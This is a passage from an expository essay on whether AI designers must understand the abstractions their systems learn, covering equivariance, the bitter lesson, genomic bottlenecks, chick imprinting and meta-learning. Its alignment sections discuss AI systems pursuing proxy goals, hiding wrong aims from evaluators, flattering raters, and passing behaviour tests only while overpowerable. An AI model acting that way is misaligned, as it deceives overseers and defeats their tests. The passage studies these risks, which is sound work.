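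Landgrebe and Smith discount test results because, they argue, high scores often come from answers in the training data. They cite OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI had found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, and that 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited had serious flaws. Some of these flaws were tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes a model look worse than it is. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests do not prove their thesis, and they call language models very effective at programming when people review the output carefully. This weakens the case that designers must have a model first, because nobody wrote down a model of programming skill before these systems acquired it.

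### A theorem about learning from people

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a mathematical version of the case in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any machine learning method, present or future. If learning human-like behaviour is infeasible even for her, data cannot replace understanding.

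Dr. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves roughly as people do. For a situation s, let B_s be the set of things a person might do, and let B be the set of all possible behaviours. A random choice from B falls in B_s with probability |B_s|/|B|. The program A only has to beat this by a margin:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the maximum length of a description of the situation. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, though no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. The learning method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success meets the same condition.

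Van Rooij and colleagues claim that even this modest task is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows too fast for any computer to handle. Their proof relates it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives a supply of sample inputs with yes/no outputs, and is promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every output or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to find out which is true. It is NP-hard, so a fast solution would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that worked on all data, she could run it on the samples and check whether the resulting program beat a coin toss. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so such a method almost certainly does not exist.

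Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, not on all data. The proof treats the two as the same because its only condition on the data is that a fast program could have generated them. If human behaviour were replaced with photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, the same proof would show that no machine can learn to classify them, although machines do. It would even rule out learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint.

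The condition on the data excludes some hopeless cases but leaves in others, such as the output of cryptographic functions designed to be impossible to reverse. Human behaviour has much more usable structure. A record of human chess moves, for example, follows the rules of chess. Guerzhoy argues that a repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and would have to account for the biases of actual learners, since a bias that suits the data can make learning feasible where a blind search is not. The no-free-lunch dispute was similar, except that Wolpert averaged over all labellings and this theorem considers the worst case.

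A defender of the theorem could point out that people can encrypt messages with pen and paper, so some human behaviour really is unlearnable. Guerzhoy answers that learning this behaviour might become easy if the records included the intermediate steps. If the records left out a secret key, nobody would expect a learner to predict the result, and we would learn little about intelligence from its failure.

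Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. Language models now produce plausible human replies far more often than chance would, but this cannot refute a theorem about what happens as situations grow longer without limit. The theorem is also about the worst possible data, so it does not support van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion that systems built in the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to resemble even a coherent part of a human mind.

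### The bitter lesson

Other researchers think that building designers' understanding of a field into a system often does harm. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) finds a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Building in researchers' knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a method that relies on more computation eventually overtakes the system. He attributes this to the falling price of computation, which benefits methods that can use ever more of it, and he names two, search and learning.

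One of his examples is a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, in which some entrants used detailed knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did more computation beat them, and later networks that relied even less on human knowledge did better still. In computer chess, Deep Blue won by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. But Deep Blue also used some of its programmers' knowledge of chess, so it is a less clear example than speech recognition.

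Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex for designers to write down, and that designers should build in only methods for discovering them. He would leave out ideas about space, objects and symmetries. But he also observes that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Convolution expresses a symmetry, so the history he describes supports a milder rule than the one he recommends.

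Language models are an awkward case for the lesson because they use enormous amounts of computation but learn from what people have written. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that they were a clear example of it, since they take in so much human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. The economist Brad DeLong reposted the essay that month in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025) and agreed that general methods using computation keep winning. But he asked which problems are similar enough to search and learning for this to continue, and what designers should do when the gains from language models diminish.

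*Nurturing Superintelligence*, a short opinion post from 2026, claims that weaker biases always outperform stronger ones given enough computation and data. This is true when the stronger bias is wrong. A correct bias removes only wrong hypotheses, so a learner without it may catch up but has no reason to do better, unless the bias takes a lot of computation or makes training harder.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, writing in Communications of the ACM, objects to discarding knowledge that people already have. He separates explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words. Nobody can say exactly how they recognise a face, so machines had to learn to do it from examples. But the rules of Rubik's Cube are simple and known. He finds it perplexing that researchers had a system learn to solve the puzzle from billions of examples instead of using those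 rules. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to be told the company's procedures and insists on inferring them by watching. Discarding knowledge can also make systems less safe. Surgical markings on the skin next to harmless moles caused errors in a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma.

AlphaZero, which was given the rules but learned its strategy, suggests a way to reconcile Sutton and Kambhampati. The rules are exact and remain true however well the program plays, whereas strategy consists of heuristics that a stronger player might reject. A designer who expects to be outperformed can safely make exact knowledge a hard bias and should leave the system free to revise everything else, though it is difficult to know which beliefs are exact.

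### What a convolution assumes

Convolution shows how little a designer may need to know about the abstractions a network ends up using. A fully connected layer that turns a 32 by 32 greyscale image into another grid of the same size has 1,048,576 weights, because each of its 1,024 outputs has a separate weight for each of the image's 1,024 pixels.

If the designer assumes that the pixels close to a point are enough to tell what is there, each output needs only a 3 by 3 patch of pixels, which leaves 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 weights, ignoring the borders. If the designer also assumes that position does not change what a thing is, all the outputs can share the same weights, so the layer has 9 weights instead of more than a million.

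Training still has to find values for those nine weights. It might set the left column to −1, the middle column to 0 and the right column to 1. On an evenly lit patch, the pixels multiplied by these weights add up to 0. If the left and middle columns of the patch are dark (0) and the right column is bright (1), they add up to 3. The filter now detects vertical edges, although the designer never defined an edge. Real networks have many filters in each layer, and later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so some later filters come to respond to eyes or whole faces, which nobody defined either.

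The general name for this property is *equivariance*. A network f is equivariant to a set of transformations if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g in the set and every input x. For a convolution, g is a shift, and the formula means that shifting a picture before filtering it gives the same result as shifting it afterwards. The designer has stated how cases relate to one another without stating what any of them is. This is why people who could not begin to define a cat can give a useful bias to a network that will recognise cats better than they do.

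The designer does have to be right about the symmetry. A digit reader that ignored rotation could not tell a 6 from a 9. Symmetries in physics can be just as easy to get wrong. A tower of blocks turned on its side falls differently unless gravity is turned with it.

### Do built-in symmetries still help at scale?

A network with enough examples might learn a symmetry without the designer building it in, so building it in would only reduce the data needed. Researchers at Google tested this for images in 2020 with the *vision transformer*. It cuts a picture into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and processes them much as a language model processes words. The network can combine information from any patches from the first layer onwards, and it has to learn which patches are neighbours.

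Trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the vision transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. With about 300 million pictures for the initial training, the largest version reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same collection, and used only about a quarter of the computation. The model with weaker assumptions did better once data were plentiful, though it still applies the same weights to every patch and so keeps part of the assumption about position. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind found that convolutional networks could match vision transformers when given similar amounts of training computation. At that scale, the stronger bias seems to have made little difference.

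The record in biology is similar. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, had a component whose calculations stayed the same however the whole protein was turned or moved. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024 to cover other molecules as well, dropped this component and learned from randomly rotated examples. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) cites AlphaFold 3 as an influential system whose developers found no benefit in equivariant architectures, which have such symmetries built in. But AlphaFold 3's designers still used their knowledge of the symmetry when they chose to rotate the examples. Much else changed between the two versions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the built-in symmetry.

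Brehmer and colleagues simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten solid objects fall and collide. They trained two transformers to predict the objects' next positions from their positions at two earlier moments. One was a standard transformer, and the other had equivariance to shifts, rotations and reflections built in.

With practically unlimited data, the equivariant network had about half the error of the standard one at every training budget, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. For a budget of C operations, the best achievable errors closely followed

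standard: 1.03 / C^0.268  equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236.

According to the first formula, the standard network would need about 2^(1/0.268) ≈ 13 times as much computation to halve its error, so the symmetry helped a lot. The two curves slowly approach each other and would meet at about 10²⁷ operations. But that is far outside the experiment's range, and the exponents are uncertain enough that the curves might never meet.

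The experiment also compared training sets of different sizes at a fixed budget. The standard network fell further behind when it had fewer distinct examples. Adding rotated and shifted copies let it catch up, as long as training repeated the examples thousands of times.

Brehmer and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. They tested one task, and the largest language models of the time used about a million times more computation than their biggest runs. They also measured computation by counting idealised operations, but two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time. The equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently, which could cancel much of its advantage. In preliminary tests, both networks had also improved substantially when the designers built in the fact that solid objects keep their shape, so even the "standard" network contained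 some physics.

A network can violate a symmetry that its designers built in. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports such violations in networks designed for equivariance, and finds that model size, the amount of data and the training recipe can matter more than the architecture. Networks of every type respected the symmetries less well on new data than on their training data.

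A correct symmetry may help most on new kinds of data. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes a learned method for drawing samples from probability distributions. One version is built to be equivariant to changes of scale, so that if the distribution is stretched, its samples stretch too. That version generalised better to altered problems but did somewhat worse on the family it was trained on. According to the paper, the version without the symmetry learned the typical scale of its training problems, which helped on those problems but hurt on others. This is a single algorithm, but it suggests that building in a symmetry could still help even with more training data of the same kind.

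### Three kinds of understanding

So far, "understanding" has meant a designer's grasp of a domain, of a symmetry of the domain, or of how learning works. The successful systems required these in different proportions.

| System | Knowledge of the domain | Knowledge of a symmetry | Knowledge of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built speech recognisers of the 1970s | Words, speech sounds, the vocal tract | Little | Little |
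| Convolutional networks | Enough to label the pictures | Position does not change what a thing is | How to train many layers of filters |
| AlphaFold 3 | Known molecular structures to learn from | Turning a molecule does not change it | How to train on randomly rotated examples |
| Equivariant transformer of Brehmer and colleagues | Solid objects keep their shape | Physics is the same in every place and direction, if gravity turns too | How to train a transformer with the symmetry built in |
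| Language models | Very little grammar or subject knowledge | Little beyond reusing the same weights for every word | How to train very large networks on text |

Over time, designers have needed to know less about the domain and more about learning. Most of their knowledge about learning is practical. Engineers know which networks improve with more data and computation, and roughly by how much, but not fully why. Brehmer and colleagues had to test by experiment how equivariance affects performance at scale because no accepted theory could predict it.

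So designers do not need to understand the abstractions a system will use, at least where they can measure its performance. This answers Yudkowsky's claim about what people can build, but not the complaint that they will not understand the system they have built.

### Not knowing what one has built

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, takes up that complaint in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). Early AI researchers wanted a theory of how minds work but failed to find one. Their successors get results by training huge networks on huge amounts of data. Soares accepts Sutton's lesson insofar as he expects the fastest route to more powerful systems to keep revealing little about how they work.

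As a result, he argues, people have little idea what serves as motivation inside a language model, or how training on human ratings affects it. A model's good answers to moral questions are mostly evidence that it can predict what people would say or would like to hear. Soares expects training to produce systems that pursue things that were merely correlated with the training signal, in odd and specific ways their makers would not guess.

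Without a theory, real solutions are also hard to tell from fake ones. If one company reports that its system rarely uses bad words, and another that its system failed a test of the ability to deceive, a regulator has no sound basis for judging either claim. Soares compares the problem to testing a future dictator, Bob, by making him mock-dictator of a small town. Bob may behave well, but the townspeople can still overpower him, so his conduct is poor evidence of what he would do with an army. Predicting that requires knowing something about how he thinks.

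A commenter on Soares's post objects that people often build a working machine before they understand it. The Wright brothers improved their gliders by experiment, discovered that much of the accepted aerodynamics was wrong, and worked out how to steer once they had a glider good enough to practise on. Language models likewise give researchers something to study that earlier theorists of the mind lacked. Soares regards research into how networks work internally as a foundation for a future science, though he expects it to make systems more capable before it makes them safe.

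The comparison with gliders works better for a system's skill than for its aims. If a glider steers badly, its builders see it crash and can fix it. But a wrong aim can stay hidden, as with the assistant that learns to give whatever answers its raters will accept.

Designers might hope to do for honesty what convolution does for vision, by specifying a symmetry without defining the concept. One candidate symmetry is that the truth of a factual claim does not depend on what the person asking hopes to hear. A designer could train a system on the same question from people with opposite hopes and penalise it for giving them different answers, without needing to know the correct answer.

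This would discourage one kind of flattery, but a system that told everyone the same popular falsehood would still satisfy the symmetry. A convolution also leaves most of the task unsolved. It cannot determine which pictures show cats, so people label examples, which they can do because they recognise cats. They cannot label honest answers in the same way when the questions are too hard for them.

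## What does evolution show about a designer with no understanding?

Evolution has no knowledge, whereas the designer of a convolution knows at least that an object's position does not change what it is. Genes vary at random, and the variants whose carriers leave more offspring become more common, much as Ashby's amplifier selects from random variety. Evolution is still a designer, because it determines how animal brains grow and what they find rewarding. It has also produced humans, who can learn chemistry and law although their genes contain nothing about either.

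Evolution gives animals some skills that they don't have to learn. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. In other cases, evolution supplies only a framework for learning. Young rats form a mental map the first time they leave the nest, but each has to learn what belongs on it.

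### Fitting a brain into a genome

The human genome is far too small to contain a wiring diagram of the brain. It has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, which come in four kinds and so carry at most 2 bits each. That gives the whole genome a capacity of about 6 × 10⁹ bits, less than a gigabyte. Zador estimates that the human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Identifying one synapse's target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so listing every connection would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so a yes/no table of all their possible connections takes 302² ≈ 91,000 bits and would fit easily in its genome, which can hold about 200 million.

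A large brain must therefore grow from rules. The one-line rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Zador calls the compression of wiring into a small set of rules the *genomic bottleneck*. He suggests this bottleneck may be an advantage, because a genome with no room for details favours wiring that works in many situations. For example, the parts of the brain that process sight and sound have quite similar wiring. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so biology does not seem to have forced the human genome to be so small.

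Counting bits gives only an upper limit on what genes can specify. It also treats the genome as text, but Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) warns that the genome is neither a blueprint nor an algorithm.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much skill a small "genomic" network can pass to a much larger one by generating its weights. Each neuron in the large network had a binary label, and the small network took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly on its task, trained the small network to reproduce the new weights, and then rebuilt the large network from the small network's imperfect copy. They repeated this 500 times for a network that reads handwritten digits. The small network had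 too few parameters to memorise the weights, so the process favoured weights that follow a compact rule.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy of the rebuilt network before any training | Accuracy of an ordinary network after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

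Guessing would score 10% on either task. In the video game BeamRider, the rebuilt network played almost as well as a trained one, even at about 3,500-fold compression.

Zador had hoped that a bottleneck would lead to networks that learn rapidly, and the experiments give this limited support. On the photographs, rebuilt networks started at a higher level but improved along the same curve as ordinary ones. A network rebuilt from the digit task learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a network with random weights. The results were better when Shuvaev and colleagues moved from photographs to house numbers. When only the first layer was carried over, a network with the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for one with an uncompressed copy. Carrying over the last two layers slowed learning.

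The experiment also differs from evolution in that what the large network learned in one round went into the genome for the next, whereas what animals learn does not enter their genes. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this, and used gradient descent instead of blind selection because it is much faster. Their results show that a small genome can hold a lot of skill, but not how easily random variation would find such a genome.

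The researchers rewarded a simulated cheetah for moving forward, and ordinary networks often learned to make it tumble on its head or slide on its back, which the designers did not want. Networks built through a 4.9-fold bottleneck made it run normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. It was fortunate that people also preferred the simpler solution, because a bottleneck favours solutions that are easy to compress, regardless of whether people want them.

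### How a chick finds its mother

Chicks soon know their own mother from other hens. Their genome could not contain a description of her, because hens differ and which one will be nearby cannot be known in advance. Chicks instead learn to recognize her by *imprinting*, in which a young animal becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees soon after hatching or birth. *The two-process theory of face processing* (Johnson, Senju and Tomalski, 2014) describes how this works.

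In a laboratory without a hen, a day-old chick will imprint on almost any conspicuous moving object larger than a matchbox, such as a rotating red box. In the wild, chicks invariably imprint on their mother. The first clue to why came from chicks with damage to a part of the forebrain called the IMM. The damage severely impaired the preference for a red box in chicks trained on one, but only mildly affected chicks trained on a stuffed hen. Something outside the IMM seemed to be drawing them to the hen.

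Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn raised chicks in the dark and let them choose between a stuffed hen and objects made by cutting up and jumbling a hen's pelt. The chicks turned towards the features of the head and neck, as long as they were arranged correctly. They turned just as readily towards the heads of other bird species.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that the chick has two largely independent brain systems. An inborn one makes it turn towards anything with roughly the head and neck of a bird. The other, in the IMM, learns about whatever the chick is looking at. The inborn system only has to point the chick's eyes in the right direction; it doesn't have to label the hen or filter what the learning system receives. Since the mother is usually close by, most of what the chick then learns is about her.

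The chick's learning system supplies the detail. McCabe (2026) reports in *Filial Imprinting* that after four 50-minute sessions with a lifelike model hen, chicks could tell it from another model with similar plumage. After brief exposure to an object, chicks for a time prefer something slightly different, which would lead them to look at their mother from new angles. Chicks that saw two views of a model hen in rapid alternation later found it harder to tell the views apart, which suggests that they had grouped them as views of one thing. The chick therefore builds its own abstract concept of its mother.

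Chicks have other crude preferences that help. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* lists preferences for red, which is prominent on chickens' heads, and for objects that move by themselves. According to *Fetal blockade of nicotinic acetylcholine transmission causes autism-like impairment*, seeing any moving object soon after hatching may strengthen the inborn preferences and lengthen the period when imprinting is possible. *Face detection mechanisms* reports that even newly hatched tortoises that have never seen a face prefer face-like patterns.

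Human babies may work in a similar way. *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) describes a test of 24 newborns with an average age of 37 minutes. The babies' eyes followed a moving drawing of a face through 48 degrees on average, a scrambled face through 40 degrees and a blank outline through 21. Some researchers have argued that newborns prefer faces only because faces happen to suit their blurry vision. Johnson and colleagues reply that the arrangement of the features still matters when experimenters control for this. Even a preference for certain blurry patterns would lead a baby to look at faces, which is enough to give the learning system the right material.

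So a rough pointer and a learner can together replace a definition. The pointer only has to distinguish hens from other things near a nest, not one hen from another. This is encouraging for a designer who can recognise a few crude signs of a concept but could never define it. However, the method depends on a hen being there. When an experimenter replaces the hen with a red box, the same learning system attaches the chick to the box, and nothing in the chick detects the mistake.

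### How inborn rewards could shape learning

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed that much of the brain is organised along these lines. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher, presents the theory in an essay for Asterisk. Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, starts with very little knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed at birth. It produces reflexes and the reward signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns.

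Rewarding reproduction itself would do little to shape most of an animal's behaviour, because the signal would come far too late. The steering subsystem instead rewards things that led to survival and reproduction in the past, such as food, warmth, play and company. To do this, it needs its own senses. In mammals, the superior colliculus detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Johnson and colleagues think the equivalent structure in chicks probably turns them towards hens.

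The theory also has to explain how fixed circuits can respond to ideas that people learn. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire will feel ashamed, though no inborn circuit could contain the concept of "scientist". Byrnes suggests that the brain contains many "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. In one of his examples, an inborn circuit makes a baby laugh when there are slight signs of danger but the baby is basically safe, as in tickling. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem, strengthens the connections that help it predict laughter and weakens the others. As the child's concepts become more abstract, the assessor can respond to jokes that the inborn circuit could never detect.

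Neuroscience supports parts of this. Marblestone cites a 2023 study in *Nature* which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put detailed instructions there and left the cortex more generic. Other researchers have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that drive isolated animals to seek company. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons signal whether a note came closer to the song the bird is copying, and fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that signal to different parts of a learning centre. These findings are good evidence that brains have many specialised teaching signals. The evidence for Thought Assessors is much weaker, and Marblestone says the theory is far from validated in its details.

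### Can genes refer to a learned concept?

Developers who want to find the concept "tree" in a trained neural network do not know in advance where training will have put it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks the genome faces the same difficulty. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner (2022) argues that the concept "death" forms at no predictable place in a person's brain, so genes cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death and responds with fear. He infers that evolution could not have hard-coded many human values and biases. On his website, TurnTrout, he asks why people almost always care about other people if the genome cannot specify a circuit that rewards thoughts about them.

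One objection is that genes could identify a concept through examples without encoding its location in the brain. Suppose the genome encoded a few crude tree-like patterns, and the grown brain strengthened connections from whichever neurons responded to them most. Those neurons would probably include the ones that represent trees. Imprinting and Byrnes's laughter example work in much the same way. This method should work well for trees, which have a typical appearance, but less well for death, which does not.

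Another objection is that genetic differences account for part of the variation in what people value. *The heritability of human values* raises this against the theory of values that Turner developed with the AI researcher Quintin Pope. But a heritable trait need not be hard-coded. Mathematical ability is partly heritable too, although our distant ancestors did no algebra. Genes can affect how quickly someone learns, or what they find rewarding, without containing any of the concepts involved.

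A comment on *The heritability of human values* offers a rough guess that describing the brain's inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of simplified code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. On this view, Turner is right that genes cannot point directly to most learned concepts. But his title overstates the case if indirect methods count, because a few thousand lines about rewards can have a strong and fairly predictable influence on what people come to value.

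### What contraception shows about aims

Evolution has no intentions, but writers on AI often treat *inclusive genetic fitness* as its aim. This is an organism's success in spreading its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Few people try to maximise it. People want other things, including sex. Among our ancestors, a desire for sex usually led to offspring whether or not anybody wanted them, so there was little selection for a desire for offspring as such. Many people now use contraception to have sex without having children. This is an example of distribution shift, because the environment changed and people kept following a desire that had spread when it usually led to offspring.

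Some writers expect the same to happen with AI. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, one character predicts that a superintelligent system's goals will bear no resemblance to the quantity its developers trained it on. The other, Simplicia, objects that people constantly train systems for very specific tasks and get systems that do them. Her evidence is good for tasks like those in training, but contraception is a mismatch that appeared only when circumstances changed.

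Others deny that evolution failed. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that intelligence greatly increased the human population, which is success by evolution's own measure. It adds that if intelligent species often lost interest in reproducing, we should find traces of earlier ones that built cities and then died out. The absence of such traces is weak evidence about contraception, since reliable methods are only a few generations old. In a discussion of *The evolution argument sucks*, one participant observes that people produce far more babies than chance would, but far fewer than they could. He thinks whether to call this "aligned" is a matter of interpretation, though he would probably call an AI with this relationship to its training signal misaligned. The reply was that evolution could have given people a stronger drive to have babies, so the drive we have may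 reflect a trade-off rather than a failure.

A designer needs to know what a system will pursue when it gets new options, and counting people does not settle that. Evolution's record here is mixed. Affection for children and a wish for company survived the move from small bands to cities fairly well. Inborn circuits can detect crude signs of children and company, such as a baby's face. But no sense organ detects genetic fitness, and no ancestor had the concept, so there was nothing for a reward to attach to. An AI developer who wants to instil honesty would need to know whether it is more like affection for children or more like genetic fitness.

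### Is AI training like evolution?

In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can), Pope argues that the way people learn from their inborn rewards tells us more about AI than evolution does. Pope (2023) gives a reason in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Each generation of animals learns over many billions of steps in total, but when the animals die, everything they learned disappears except for a slight change in which genes are common. AI training, by contrast, changes the network's weights directly and keeps the result. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities leap ahead, as human abilities did once civilisation began, while its good behaviour fails to keep up. Pope holds that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution.

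On his account, evolution barely supervised human learning. It set the rewards in advance, and people then did far more learning than selection could correct. Developers, by contrast, can test a system during training, reward the exact behaviour they want and start again if they dislike the result. They can also give feedback about abstractions such as honesty, whereas evolution could never have rewarded a thought about fitness.

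These advantages are real, but developers can still reward only what they can recognise. Some AI systems now work through long chains of reasoning, or act for hours, before anyone judges the result, which puts their developers somewhat closer to evolution's position. Pope's preferred comparison is also only partly reassuring, because people's inborn rewards lead most of them to care about others but also make some of them addicted to drugs. We therefore can't infer from evolution how often training will produce the wrong aims, but evolution does provide one clear case in which selection for a result produced a capable learner that wanted something else.

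### The cost of designing without understanding

Evolution needed an enormous number of trials. Zador writes of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years, most of whose lives contributed almost nothing to later genomes. Meta-learning is a much faster counterpart. But however fast the process is, selection by results also keeps whatever side effects come with success. The ability to plan and reason presumably spread because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it later allowed people to invent contraception. A designer working this way discovers side effects only after they have appeared. Evolution could continue after a variant turned out badly, but people might not get a second attempt with a system more capable than themselves.

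Natural selection has produced at least one case in which the weaker party steers the stronger. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has pointed to the maternal instinct, which gives a baby considerable control over a much more capable mother. Marblestone thinks this could become a research programme, though a speculative one. But selection, rather than the baby, designed the instinct over many generations, and none of those mothers could redesign her own instincts.

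In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers a weaker designer that does have wishes. He imagines that ants have made humans serve them, but doesn't try to explain how, since real ants could not do this. He asks whether any version of the arrangement would satisfy the ants, and presents seven versions as memoirs by humans who live under them.

In one memoir, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near an ant colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms so that they can release the animals beside the ants and spear them, and some ants die in the process. The reward roughly tracked what the ants wanted, just as a chick's preference for heads and necks roughly picks out hens. The chick's preference works because a chick cannot make hens, whereas humans can produce as many anteaters as they like. The ants could not have foreseen this or understood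 it afterwards.

Tighter limits cause a different failure. In another memoir, humans are allowed to do only things that ants can recognise, such as redirecting an infected ant away from the colony. When a fungus spreads, the humans know what it is but can't use an antifungal treatment under this rule, and many colonies collapse. In the last memoir, a human council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, because ants that could understand relativity would no longer be much like ants.

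The story exaggerates the gap between people and any AI system that exists today, and Conitzer acknowledges that a smaller gap would change the conclusion. If people could follow a superhuman system's reasoning with enough time and help, they could still contribute usefully to its decisions. He is not confident that people could always follow its reasoning, since they still struggle to grasp quantum physics intuitively a century after its discovery.

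## Can a prior be passed on through training data?

Natural selection needed many generations to shape how animals learn. Meta-learning lets people do the same for a neural network much faster, by training it on many related tasks. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until the network does one task well. A common form of meta-learning instead looks for initial weights that let the network learn any task of that kind with a little ordinary training.

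For example, suppose a learner has a single weight, each task is to match a hidden number, and one training step moves the weight halfway towards that number. If the hidden number is always 9, 10 or 11, the best starting weight is 10, because one step then leaves an error of at most 0.5. A learner that starts at 0 is off by 4.5 to 5.5 after one step. Meta-learning finds a good starting weight by training a copy of the learner on one task, measuring the remaining error, and shifting the original starting weight in the direction that would have reduced this error. It then repeats this with other tasks.

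*Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes initial weights found in this way as a learned prior. In the example, the prior is that the answer is close to 10. This bias is soft, since enough further training can move the weight to 50. In principle, a designer can therefore choose the bias by choosing the tasks.

### Writing a prior as a generator of tasks

*One model for the learning of language* (Yang and Piantadosi, 2022) describes a program that learns small artificial languages from a handful of examples. It uses Bayesian reasoning to combine the examples with a prior that favours short rules. Given the strings a, aa and aaa, it infers that the language contains every string of a's, because that rule is shorter than a list of the three. But the program must search an enormous number of possible rules, so it cannot handle a large body of ordinary English.

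In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to give a neural network a similar preference for short rules without writing it into the network's code. Their method, *inductive bias distillation*, has three steps.

The first step is to write the prior as a program that generates tasks. Here each task was to learn a *formal language*, a set of strings that follow an exact rule. The program builds rules from a few basic operations. One rule might be "an A, then one or more C's, then F or B", which gives ACF, ACB, ACCF and so on. One of the operations nests copies of a pattern inside one another, giving AB, AABB and AAABBB. Another makes separate parts of a string match. The program is more likely to produce rules that use few operations, so the prior favors simplicity.

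The second step is to run the program. McCoy and Griffiths had it invent 25,000 languages and produce sample strings from each.

The third step is meta-learning. Let Mᵢ be the network's initial weights after i languages. A copy of the network trains on some strings from the next language and ends up with weights M′ᵢ. It then has to predict other strings from the same language, one symbol at a time, and L(M′ᵢ) measures its error. In its basic form, the method updates the initial weights by

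Mᵢ₊₁ = Mᵢ − γ∇L(M′ᵢ),

where γ sets the size of the step and ∇ is the gradient with respect to Mᵢ. The formula moves the initial weights in the direction that would have made the copy's training more successful.

A designer who already has a good prior may have to rewrite it before a network can learn it from examples. Yang and Piantadosi had a prior over languages, but when McCoy and Griffiths sampled 10,000 languages from it, 94.4% contained only one string. This matters little for a program that compares rules against data, because the data soon exclude the trivial rules. But a network learning the prior from samples would see almost nothing but these one-string languages. McCoy and Griffiths therefore chose different basic operations, which produced more varied languages.

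### What the network gained

McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on the 56 formal languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used, all of which they had kept out of the meta-learning. They trained it on between 1 and 10,000 strings from each language and ran the whole experiment 40 times. They measured performance with an F-score, which compares the 25 strings the network produces most often with the 25 most common strings in the language and has a maximum of 1.

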